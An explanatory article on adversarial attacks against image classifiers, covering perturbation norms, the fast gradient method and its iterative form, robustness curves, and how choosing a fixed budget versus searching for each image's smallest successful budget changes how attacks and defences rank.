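# Comparing adversarial attacks fairly when each input needs a different perturbation budget

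## Adversarial attacks and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The usual illustration is an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A good classifier puts most of the probability on "dog" when it is given a photograph of a dog, but after a small change to the pixels, often too small for a person to see, it may put most of it on "aeroplane".

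Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered pictures that the network AlexNet had classified correctly, and in one published set AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points to work from 2004 on spam filters, and credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering, in 2013, much the same gradient-based way to produce adversarial examples.

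An adversarial attack is a procedure for making adversarial examples. Researchers compare new attacks with simpler ones, especially the fast gradient method (FGM) and its iterative form (I-FGM). Both need full access to the network and take a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make to the input. Some images change class after a tiny alteration and others need a much larger one, so the choice of ε considerably affects how strong these baselines look.

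An untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class chosen beforehand, which is harder. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used three choices of target: a random wrong class (the "average case"), the easiest wrong class to reach (the "best case") and the hardest (the "worst case"). *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the elastic-net attack, used the same three settings. One image can therefore need three different budgets under the same attack, depending on the target.

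### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget limits the size of the change to an input, which these attacks measure with a norm. For example, an image might have three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the original is x₀ = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and the altered version is x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.6), the change is δ = (0.1, 0, −0.2).

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3.
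- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.2.

A value of ε can be interpreted only if its norm is known, because different norms can rank the same two changes differently. In a three-pixel image, changing one pixel by 0.3 and changing all three by 0.1 both have an L1 size of 0.3, but the first has an L∞ size of 0.3 and the second 0.1. The gap between norms widens with the number of pixels. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and changing each by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L1 size of 78.4.

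The same goes for the pixel scale. Some papers measure brightness from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 in those papers equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1.

### The fast gradient method

FGM starts from the loss that engineers use to train the network. Write J(x, t) for the loss of image x with respect to class t. With the usual cross-entropy loss this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to t, so a low loss means that the network favours t. The gradient ∇J(x₀, t) has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. A targeted attack has to bring the loss for its target class down, so it moves every pixel against its entry. Under the L∞ norm the update is

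x = x₀ − ε · sign(∇J(x₀, t)),

where sign replaces each entry by +1, −1 or 0. This version often goes by the name FGSM, the fast gradient sign method. For an untargeted attack the minus becomes a plus and the true class takes the place of t, since the aim is now to raise the loss of the right answer.

Suppose the gradient at the three-pixel image is (2, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1. Its signs are (+1, −1, +1), so the attack darkens the first and third pixels by 0.1 and brightens the second by 0.1, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). If a pixel had gone below 0 or above 1, the attack would have clipped it to the valid range.

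The sign rule comes from treating the loss as linear near x₀. Then a change δ alters the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change to that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is lowest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry. In the example, the loss should fall by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.5, and no other change within the budget would lower it further.

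For the L1 and L2 norms, FGM keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and scales the whole gradient to length ε:

x = x₀ − ε · ∇J(x₀, t) / ‖∇J(x₀, t)‖, with the L1 or the L2 norm in the denominator.

The gradient (2, −1, 2) has an L2 norm of 3. With an L2 budget of 0.3, the attack subtracts 0.3 × (2, −1, 2)/3 = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), which gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.6). The L1 norm of the same gradient is 5, and an L1 budget of 0.5 gives the same image, because the L1 and L2 versions always move along the same line and differ only in how they measure distance. Under the straight-line assumption, this direction is the best one for L2 but not for L1. Using the whole L1 budget of 0.5 on the first pixel would lower the loss by 1.0, while the FGM step lowers it by 0.9. The L1 version of FGM is therefore a somewhat weak baseline by construction.

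Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the sign version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use them in bulk during training, to harden networks against them. Earlier methods ran a slow optimisation for every image, while FGM needs a single gradient. Carlini and Wagner stress that its designers aimed for speed and that it should not be expected to find the smallest possible change.

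The single step works better the closer the loss is to linear. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, the sign step is exactly the worst change within the budget. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a model that tells 3s from 7s and raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The loss of a deep network curves, and Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) note in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that the linear assumption may fail when the change is large. A bigger budget can then do less damage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran a one-step targeted attack on an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network, which classifies photographs into 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 27.2% at ε = 8 (on the 0–255 pixel scale), but rose to 29.5% at ε = 16.

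### The iterative version

I-FGM deals with the curvature by taking several short steps and computing a fresh gradient before each. With T steps, the L∞ version is

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − (ε/T) · sign(∇J(xₖ, t))), for k = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

Clip moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. For each norm, the set of images within ε of the original is called the ε-ball. For L1 and L2, each step again follows the scaled gradient, now with length ε/T.

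For the earlier image with ε = 0.1 and T = 2, each step moves a pixel by 0.05. The first gradient is again (2, −1, 2), so the first step gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.75). If the gradient at this new point is (1, 2, 1), the second pixel's entry has changed sign, so the second step darkens all three pixels and ends at (0.4, 0.2, 0.7). Single-step FGM ended at (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) because it used only the first gradient, whose sign for the second pixel was already wrong halfway through the step. In the L2 version with ε = 0.3, the first of two steps has length 0.15 and gives (0.4, 0.25, 0.7).

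The clip did nothing in this example, because T steps of size ε/T cannot add up to more than ε. Dong and colleagues therefore treat clipping and the ε/T step as alternatives. Chen and colleagues used both, with ten steps of ε/10, which is harmless. Clipping mattered in the original form of the attack, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step, whatever the budget. At ε = 8 their rule gave ten steps, which could carry a pixel two units past the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative common in later comparisons, also needs the clip because, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains, it adds a random perturbation and does not limit the step size to ε/T.

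The extra gradients make the attack much stronger. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full access to it, the untargeted single-step attack fooled the network on 72.3% of images and the iterative version fooled it on all of them.

### Two problems an attack can solve

FGM and I-FGM both start from a given ε and try to do as much damage as possible within it. In the targeted case the problem reads:

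minimise J(x₀ + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every pixel of x₀ + δ between 0 and 1.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, call methods of this kind fixed-budget attacks. Minimum-norm attacks swap the objective and the constraint:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving x₀ + δ the class t (or, untargeted, any wrong class), with the same limits on the pixels.

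Szegedy and colleagues posed this second problem, with the L2 norm, a year before FGM existed. They could not solve it exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss, and adjusted the weight until the model only just misclassified the input. The Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks belong to the same family.

On a single image, a fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails at the chosen ε, while a minimum-norm attack returns a distance. To compare them, an experimenter can run the fixed-budget attack at several values of ε and record the smallest successful budget, d. For a minimum-norm attack, d is the size of the change it found. Cinà and colleagues record the measured size of the change for fixed-budget attacks too. This size can be slightly below the budget, since the steps of I-FGM may partly cancel, but never above it.

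### From single images to a robustness curve

Once every image in a test set has its d, the result at any budget follows by counting. An image falls to the attack within budget ε exactly when d ≤ ε. The attack success rate at ε is the share of images for which that holds, and the rest make up the robustness curve:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d > ε) / (number of images).

In a hypothetical untargeted attack on five images, A to E, the model misclassifies A without any perturbation, so its d is 0. B has d = 0.02, and C and D both have d = 0.05. The attack never succeeds on E, so its d counts as infinite.

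| Budget ε | Images with d ≤ ε | Attack success rate | Robustness curve ρ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20% | 80% |
| 0.02 | A, B | 40% | 60% |
| 0.04 | A, B | 40% | 60% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C, D | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 80% | 20% |

The curve starts at the model's accuracy on clean images, steps down at each image's d, and levels off above zero if the attack never succeeds on some images. Chen and colleagues attacked only images the model had classified correctly, so a curve drawn from their sample starts at 100%.

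The literature has several versions of this plot. *Adversarial Robustness Curves (2019)* plots the error against ε, which flips the plot vertically, and Cinà and colleagues use the term "security evaluation curves". *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective (2020)* defines the curve using the shortest distance from each input to the model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. This is the ideal curve, but no attack is sure to find those distances.

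Counting by d also means that once an attack succeeds on an image at some budget, it counts as a success at every larger budget. This is fair, because a change of size 0.02 also fits within a budget of 0.05. Running FGM once at ε = 0.05 can give a different result, since the longer step can overshoot and fail where the shorter one worked. The success rate computed from d therefore never falls as ε grows, while the success rate of single runs can, as it did for the Inception network at ε = 16.

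For a targeted attack, ρ(ε) is calculated the same way, but it represents the share of images that the model does not classify as their target class. This share includes images misclassified as some third class, so the model's accuracy may be lower than ρ(ε).

The distance d that an untargeted attack returns is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on this bound. A measured curve can therefore lie above the ideal one but never below it, and a high curve may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. If two attacks are run on the same model and the same images, though, any gap between their curves comes from the attacks and from how the experimenter ran them.

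## What a single fixed budget hides, and when it is the right test

The quickest way to compare two attacks is to pick one value of ε, run both attacks on every image with that budget, and report both success rates. This gives one point on each attack's robustness curve. If the curves cross, which attack looks better depends on the choice of ε.

Suppose that two untargeted attacks, A and B, have these smallest successful budgets on the same five images:

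| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Attack B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Attack A needs very little on three images and a lot on the other two, while B needs about the same everywhere. Counting the images with a smallest successful budget of at most ε gives the success rates:

| Shared budget ε | Attack A | Attack B |
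|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.03 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.04 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.05 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 0.06 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 0.09 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 0.12 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

At ε = 0.03, A succeeds on three images and B on none, but at ε = 0.06, B succeeds on five and A still on three. Both results are correct, though they rank the attacks differently. A's success rate is 60% in both tests, so that rate alone doesn't show that the ranking depends on the budget. Comparing distances doesn't settle the ranking either, because A has the smaller median and B the smaller mean.

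### Crossing curves among real attacks

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, attributed some of the contradictory results in the literature to crossings like this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they drew the L2 curves of I-FGM and of a momentum version, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The momentum attack had the higher success rate at smaller distances, and plain I-FGM at larger ones. Both attacks were already close to 100% where the curves crossed, so plain I-FGM's lead beyond that point can only have been small.

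Even so, single-point tests were common. Of the 24 attack papers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 15 compared attacks at a single point and nine at several. Twelve of the 24 also printed curves but did not summarize them with a number.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, recorded larger reversals. They used the L0 norm, which counts how many input values an attack changes, whatever the size of each change. Their MNIST tests covered two networks that other researchers had hardened by training them on adversarial examples. Here are two pairs of attacks from those tests, with budgets of 24 and 50 pixels:

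| Network | Attack | Success rate at 24 pixels | Success rate at 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | PGD-ℓ0, a version of PGD for this norm | 74.0% | 99.9% |
| First | Sparse-RS, a random search | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| Second | Elastic-net attack | 2.1% | 55.6% |
| Second | VFGA, which adds random noise to chosen pixels | 5.0% | 39.3% |

Roughly doubling the budget reverses the order in both pairs. The two budgets are about 3% and 6% of the pixels in an MNIST digit, and neither seems like the natural one to test at.

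Papers may also use different measures. Some report the success rate at a fixed budget, and others report the median perturbation size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists these incompatible criteria among the reasons published attacks are hard to compare.

### Budgets that are too large or too small

A shared budget cannot distinguish between two attacks that both succeed on every image or both fail on every image, which is why the table of five images has a tie at each end.

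In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues report results that show how easily this happens. They ran untargeted L∞ attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and reported two numbers for each attack: the model's accuracy at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and the median of the smallest distances at which the attack succeeded. The table below gives their figures for an ordinary network and for one trained on PGD examples to harden it. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack.

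| Attack | Ordinary network: median distance | Ordinary network: accuracy at 8/255 | Hardened network: median distance | Hardened network: accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.005 | 21.6% | 0.039 | 56.0% |
| I-FGM | 0.002 | 0.0% | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| I-FGM with momentum | 0.003 | 0.0% | 0.032 | 50.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.003 | 0.0% | 0.040 | 56.5% |

On the ordinary network, three of the attacks tie at 0.0%. The budget is at least ten times each one's median distance, so a much weaker attack could have tied too. I-FGM has a slightly smaller median distance than the other two, but rounding to three decimals makes the size of the difference uncertain.

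The same budget works well on the hardened network because it is close to the median distances there, and it separates I-FGM from DeepFool by eight percentage points. The single-step attack is far behind DeepFool on the ordinary network but half a percentage point ahead of it on the hardened one. An ε that clearly separates attacks on one model can therefore be useless on another, even with the same images and norm.

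In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues report a case at the other extreme. They ran the elastic-net attack on a hardened CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 input values. The attack's success rate was 13.0% when it could change 24 values and 13.2% when it could change 50, and most of these successes were probably images that the network misclassified anyway. With no limit, the attack succeeded on every image, changing a median of 800 values. Poor results are expected here because the attack works with the L1 norm, but a test at 24 or 50 values could not distinguish it from an attack that does nothing.

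### Average distortion under a shared budget

A different problem arises when researchers run a fixed-budget attack with one ε and then report the average size of its perturbations. Nothing in FGM or I-FGM keeps the perturbation below the budget. A single L∞ step moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, and I-FGM usually ends close to ε, so the average distortion is roughly the ε the experimenter chose. A minimum-norm attack makes small changes to easy images and larger ones only to hard images, so its average looks small by comparison.

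If attack A in the example were I-FGM, it would need a shared budget of 0.12 to succeed on all five images, because image 5 needs that much. Its average distortion would then be about 0.12, although the other four images need less and the smallest successful budgets average 0.054.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) compared attacks this way in *Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack*. They proposed a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that uses the gradient to guide its search and learns a separate step length for each pixel. They tested it on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 500 images from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with a random target class for each image.

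Their main baselines included the L2 version of I-FGM. They raised its ε gradually and stopped once the attack had succeeded on all the test images. The minimum-norm attacks found a separate distance for each image. The averages were:

| Attack | Average L2 distance, CIFAR-10 | Average L2 distance, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | 0.856 | 1.083 |
| I-FGM with one shared ε | 1.409 | 1.625 |
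| Carlini–Wagner, longest run | 1.876 | 1.497 |

I-FGM's average is 65% above the new attack's on CIFAR-10 and 50% above it on ImageNet. Some of that gap comes from the protocol. On CIFAR-10, the image that needed the largest ε set the budget for the other 999, many of which presumably needed a much smaller change. Searching for the smallest ε on each image would almost certainly have lowered I-FGM's average. Zhang and colleagues give only averages, so we can't tell how much of the gap would have remained, and the new attack may well still have had the lower average.

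The handicap does not always decide the result. I-FGM still beat the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues had capped that attack at 100 iterations for each value of its trade-off constant. Both baselines were at a disadvantage, and the table cannot show which was affected more.

Both figures in such a table can be correct, but they measure different things. The minimum-norm figure estimates how far an image is from a misclassification, while the I-FGM figure estimates how large a budget is enough for the hardest image in the sample. Adding images can raise the I-FGM figure, if a new image is harder than all the others, but cannot lower it.

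### When the budget is part of the claim

A fixed budget is the right test when somebody claims that a model withstands perturbations up to a stated size. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the conditions attached to such a claim a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For image classifiers, a norm and a budget usually define the attacker's capabilities.

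Without some limit, no claim of robustness could hold, because an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of an aeroplane. A limit also makes the claim testable. If the designers of a defence claim robustness to L2 perturbations of size up to 1.5, a successful change of size 1.4 refutes the claim for that image. A change of size 0.2 would refute it equally well, but one of size 1.6 would not refute it. Carlini and colleagues add that an L∞ attack might give a useful result but would not break this defence, because its designers never claimed robustness to L∞ perturbations.

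In the five-image example, B is the better attack against a defence with a claimed budget of 0.06. A finds very small changes on images 1 to 3, but they give it no advantage because B also breaks those images within the limit. Against a claimed budget of 0.03, A is better, again because only success within the limit counts.

The budget has to come from the application, and one application may need several. In Wu and colleagues' example of an intrusion detection system, an attacker has to keep the changes small enough to escape notice while security staff are watching, but can make larger ones when the system runs unattended. They also point out that an attacker who knows the limit can tune the attack for it. A fair test at a fixed ε should therefore use each attack's best settings for that ε, which may differ from its best settings at another.

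An attacker may use any perturbation up to the budget. Single-step FGM can overshoot, so one run at the full ε may understate what the attack can achieve within the threat model.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Fixed budgets also make it practical to test many models in the same way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. Croce and Hein thought many defences looked robust because their designers had tested them with badly tuned attacks, so they wanted a test with nothing to tune.

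AutoAttack consists of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with different losses. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth is Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. APGD bases its initial step size on the budget ε, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls.

The four attacks run one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. A fixed ε makes this shortcut possible, because an image needs no further testing once any attack succeeds within the budget. In a search for the smallest change, the same success would only give an upper bound on its size, and the search would have to continue below it.

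The saving is large on weak models. Scionis and colleagues counted AutoAttack's queries, treating each forward or backward pass for one image as one query. Under L∞, it averaged 192 queries per image on a model whose accuracy it reduced to zero, and 6,691 on a model that kept 67.8% accuracy. The lower figure is close to the number of queries the first attack alone uses, since that attack runs for up to 100 iterations with two passes in each.

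Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. Such differences are easy to interpret because the norm and the budget stay the same and only the attack changes. The results show how useful a common, well-tuned test was to the field, though they do not show that a fixed budget is better than a curve.

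RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, and the ImageNet budget at 4/255 for L∞. These values came from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that a perturbation within the budget should not change an image's correct label. Croce and colleagues also wanted the threat model in the test to match the one used in training. One complaint about an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was that it tested defences under a different threat model or with excessively large perturbations.

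*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that RobustBench's budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise almost all of the resulting images as adversarial. That is a good reason to doubt that the leaderboard describes attacks on a deployed system with a detector. It is a weaker objection to what RobustBench is meant to test, which is only whether the classifier gives the right label. Readers with different threat models can each look up their own budget on a robustness curve, while a single number is useful only to readers who accept the benchmark's budget.

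Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing the curve even for a defence with a clearly stated budget, as a check on the attack. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a model still appears accurate at that budget, the attack must be failing, and its result at 8/255 can't be trusted either. A test at 8/255 alone would not reveal the problem.

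### Scoring a minimum-norm attack at a fixed budget

Minimum-norm attacks don't take ε as an input, but an experimenter can still score them at a fixed ε by discarding every larger perturbation and counting the attack as having failed on that image. Dong and colleagues did this for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack in their benchmark, returning the original image whenever the perturbation exceeded the budget. In the five-image example, a budget of 0.06 would keep attack A's changes to images 1 to 3 and discard those to images 4 and 5.

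Cinà and colleagues did the same for σ-zero, their minimum-norm attack for the L0 norm, and also stopped it on each image as soon as it found a successful perturbation within the budget. A minimum-norm attack normally keeps shrinking a perturbation after it succeeds, which is unnecessary once the perturbation fits within the budget. They ran the fixed-budget attacks separately at each budget.

Stopping early saved most of the queries and hardly affected the success rates. With a budget of 24 pixels on the two MNIST networks, σ-zero averaged 430 and 140 queries per image, compared with 2,000 for the full run, and had success rates of 83.7% and 98.1%. Discarding perturbations larger than 24 pixels from the full runs gives 83.8% and 98.0%, so one full run of a minimum-norm attack can provide the success rate at any budget.

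σ-zero did well under these rules. On six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at three budgets each, it had the highest success rate, or shared it, in 14 of 18 cases. On four ImageNet models at two budgets each, it won all eight. This is a fairly demanding test for a minimum-norm attack. A fixed-budget attack can use the whole allowance to push an image over the decision boundary, while a minimum-norm attack may finish just outside the limit and get no credit for coming close.

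### What happens to rankings when the budget changes

Researchers have studied changes in ranking mostly for defences. Dong and colleagues drew robustness curves for 16 defence models under 15 attacks and found that the order of two models could depend on ε. Their clearest example compares PGD-AT, the hardened network in the earlier table, with TRADES, another defence that trains on adversarial examples. Under attacks with full access to the network, TRADES was more accurate at an L∞ budget of 0.05, but PGD-AT was more accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues concluded that researchers should report curves as their main result. A sceptic could reply that both defences were trained for budgets of about 0.031, so 0.15 is almost five times the budget at which they were claimed to be robust.

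In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They attacked 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each, and ranked them by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

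These results come from comparing models under a fixed attack, so they apply to comparisons of attacks only by analogy. The analogy probably exaggerates the problem. Defended models differ in accuracy on clean images, so their curves start at different heights, and this alone can change their order at small budgets. Two attacks on the same model don't have this difference, because their curves start at the same point.

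It also matters whether the crossings fall above or below the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues show an L2 case in which the order changes above it. At ε = 0.5, a defence trained only against L∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9%, but at larger budgets the second defence was more accurate. Under L∞, they saw only one pair cross above the standard ε, on ImageNet. Most of the L∞ changes in order must therefore have happened at smaller budgets, and a leaderboard at the standard value gives nearly the same order as one at a larger value.

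The choice of norm made at least as much difference. Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by the area under their whole curves, which avoids choosing an ε. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first under L∞ ranked 16th of 20 under L2 and 14th under L1.

Their study also compares attacks directly. They built ensembles from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including a minimum-norm version of APGD, and kept the smallest successful change that any member found for each image. To choose the members, they started with no queries and repeatedly gave more to whichever attack was expected to give the largest improvement per query. They saved the ensemble when its total reached 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They used 17 of the defences to build the ensembles and held back the other 13 for testing.

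The table below shows the number of these 13 held-out defences on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. For the last column, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines to form a curve. They then gave this curve and the ensemble's curve an optimality score, which measures how close a curve comes to the best one the whole pool can produce.

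| Norm | Standard ε (CIFAR-10; ImageNet) | Ensemble at least as good at the standard ε | Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12; 40 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 0.5; 3.0 | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| L∞ | 8/255; 4/255 | 5 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Under L2, the ensembles won on both tests. They matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ε on all 13 defences with only 4,000 queries, and with 12,000 they lowered the models' accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on an ImageNet model whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

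Which attack does better under L∞ depends on the test. At the standard ε, AutoAttack beat the ensemble on eight of the 13 defences, by one to nine images in 1,000. It still led on eight after the ensemble's limit was raised from 8,000 to 12,000 queries. Over the whole curve, the ensemble was at least as good as AutoAttack on ten of the 13.

Each test somewhat favours one side. AutoAttack concentrates on a single budget, so a test at that budget suits it. Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles to maximise the optimality score on the 17 construction models, and the best curve in that score comes from their own pool, which does not include AutoAttack. A single ensemble run also gives the whole curve, while AutoAttack needs a new run for every budget. AutoAttack is still slightly better for checking a claim of robustness at 8/255 on most of these models, but the ensemble is better when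 the relevant budget is not yet known.

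## Finding the smallest successful budget for each input

One run of FGM or I-FGM shows only whether the attack succeeds at the chosen ε, so finding the smallest successful budget for an image takes several runs. A targeted attack needs a separate search for each pair of image and target class.

### Grid search

The simplest method tries every budget on an evenly spaced list:

1. Choose a range of budgets and a spacing, such as 0.01 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01.
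2. Run the attack on the image once at each budget.
3. Keep the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. If it never succeeded, record a failure.

An experimenter who starts with the smallest budget and works upward can stop at the first success, because every later run would use a larger budget. Chen and colleagues used a grid search for the FGM and I-FGM baselines in their elastic-net study.

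The drawback is that this takes many runs. Trying the 30 budgets listed above locates the smallest successful budget only to within 0.01. Locating it to within 0.001 would take 300 budgets.

### Bracketing and bisection

The second method uses each result to choose the next budget:

1. Run the attack at a starting budget.
2. Double the budget after a failure, or halve it after a success, until one budget has failed and a larger one has succeeded. These two budgets form a bracket.
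3. Run the attack at the midpoint of the bracket. If it succeeds, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. If it fails, the midpoint becomes the new lower end.
4. Repeat step 3 until the bracket is narrow enough or no runs are left, and record the upper end.

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues used this method for every fixed-budget attack, with ten runs per image. They started at 1/255 for L∞, 1 for L2 and 10 for L1, and shortened each run so that all ten fit within the benchmark's query limit.

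Suppose that an L∞ attack fails on an image at every budget below 10/255 and succeeds at every budget from 10/255 up. With AttackBench's settings, the search goes as follows:

| Run | Budget (× 255) | Result | Bracket (× 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | – |
| 2 | 2 | Fails | – |
| 3 | 4 | Fails | – |
| 4 | 8 | Fails | – |
| 5 | 16 | Succeeds | 8 to 16 |
| 6 | 12 | Succeeds | 8 to 12 |
| 7 | 10 | Succeeds | 8 to 10 |
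| 8 | 9 | Fails | 9 to 10 |
| 9 | 9.5 | Fails | 9.5 to 10 |
| 10 | 9.75 | Fails | 9.75 to 10 |

Five bisections narrow the bracket's width from 8/255 to 0.25/255. The recorded budget, 10/255, happens to be exact because a midpoint landed on the threshold. In general, a recorded budget could be too high by up to 0.25/255. An even grid with that spacing needs 64 runs to cover every budget up to 16/255, or 40 if the experimenter stops at the first success.

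Because the number of runs is fixed, the precision varies from image to image. A hard image uses up more runs before the first success, and its bracket is also wider to begin with:

| True threshold (× 255) | Runs until the first success | Bisections left | Final bracket width (× 255) | Width as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
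| 40 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16% |

For the image with a threshold of 100/255, the search would record 112/255. Its errors are always overestimates, so it makes a fixed-budget attack look slightly weaker than it is, mostly on the hardest images. Near the standard budget of 8/255, the effect is negligible. An experimenter who cares about much larger budgets can start the search higher or allow more runs.

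### Why a larger budget can fail where a smaller one works

Bisection assumes that success is monotone, meaning an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. When the attack fails at the midpoint, the search rules out every smaller budget without testing it. A grid search doesn't depend on this assumption.

A perfect attack would be monotone because any successful image in the ε-ball for 0.05 is also in the larger ball for 0.09. However, FGM and I-FGM try only one or a few images in each ball, and these images change with ε.

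FGM computes one gradient at the original image, so every budget leads to a point on the same ray. As ε grows, the image can enter the target class and then leave it on the far side. Suppose that a model gives each of three classes a score and chooses the highest, and that the scores along the ray are 2 − 50ε for the original class, 0.2 + 10ε for the target and −1.3 + 40ε for a third class:

| ε | Original class | Target class | Third class | Model's choice |
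|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 | Original |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | Original |
| 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Target |
| 0.06 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Third |
| 0.08 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | Third |

The targeted attack succeeds only at budgets between 0.03 and 0.05. Above 0.05, the target's score keeps rising, but the third class's score overtakes it. All three scores are linear functions of the budget, so this can happen even in a linear model, where the gradient is accurate at any distance.

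An untargeted attack on the same ray would succeed at every budget above 0.03. In a linear model, a ray that has left the original class cannot return to it, so untargeted FGM is monotone as long as no pixel reaches the limits of its range. In a deep network, a ray can return to the original class. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget of their one-step attack on Inception v3, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, so at least 2.3% of the images must have gone from a wrong label back to the right one.

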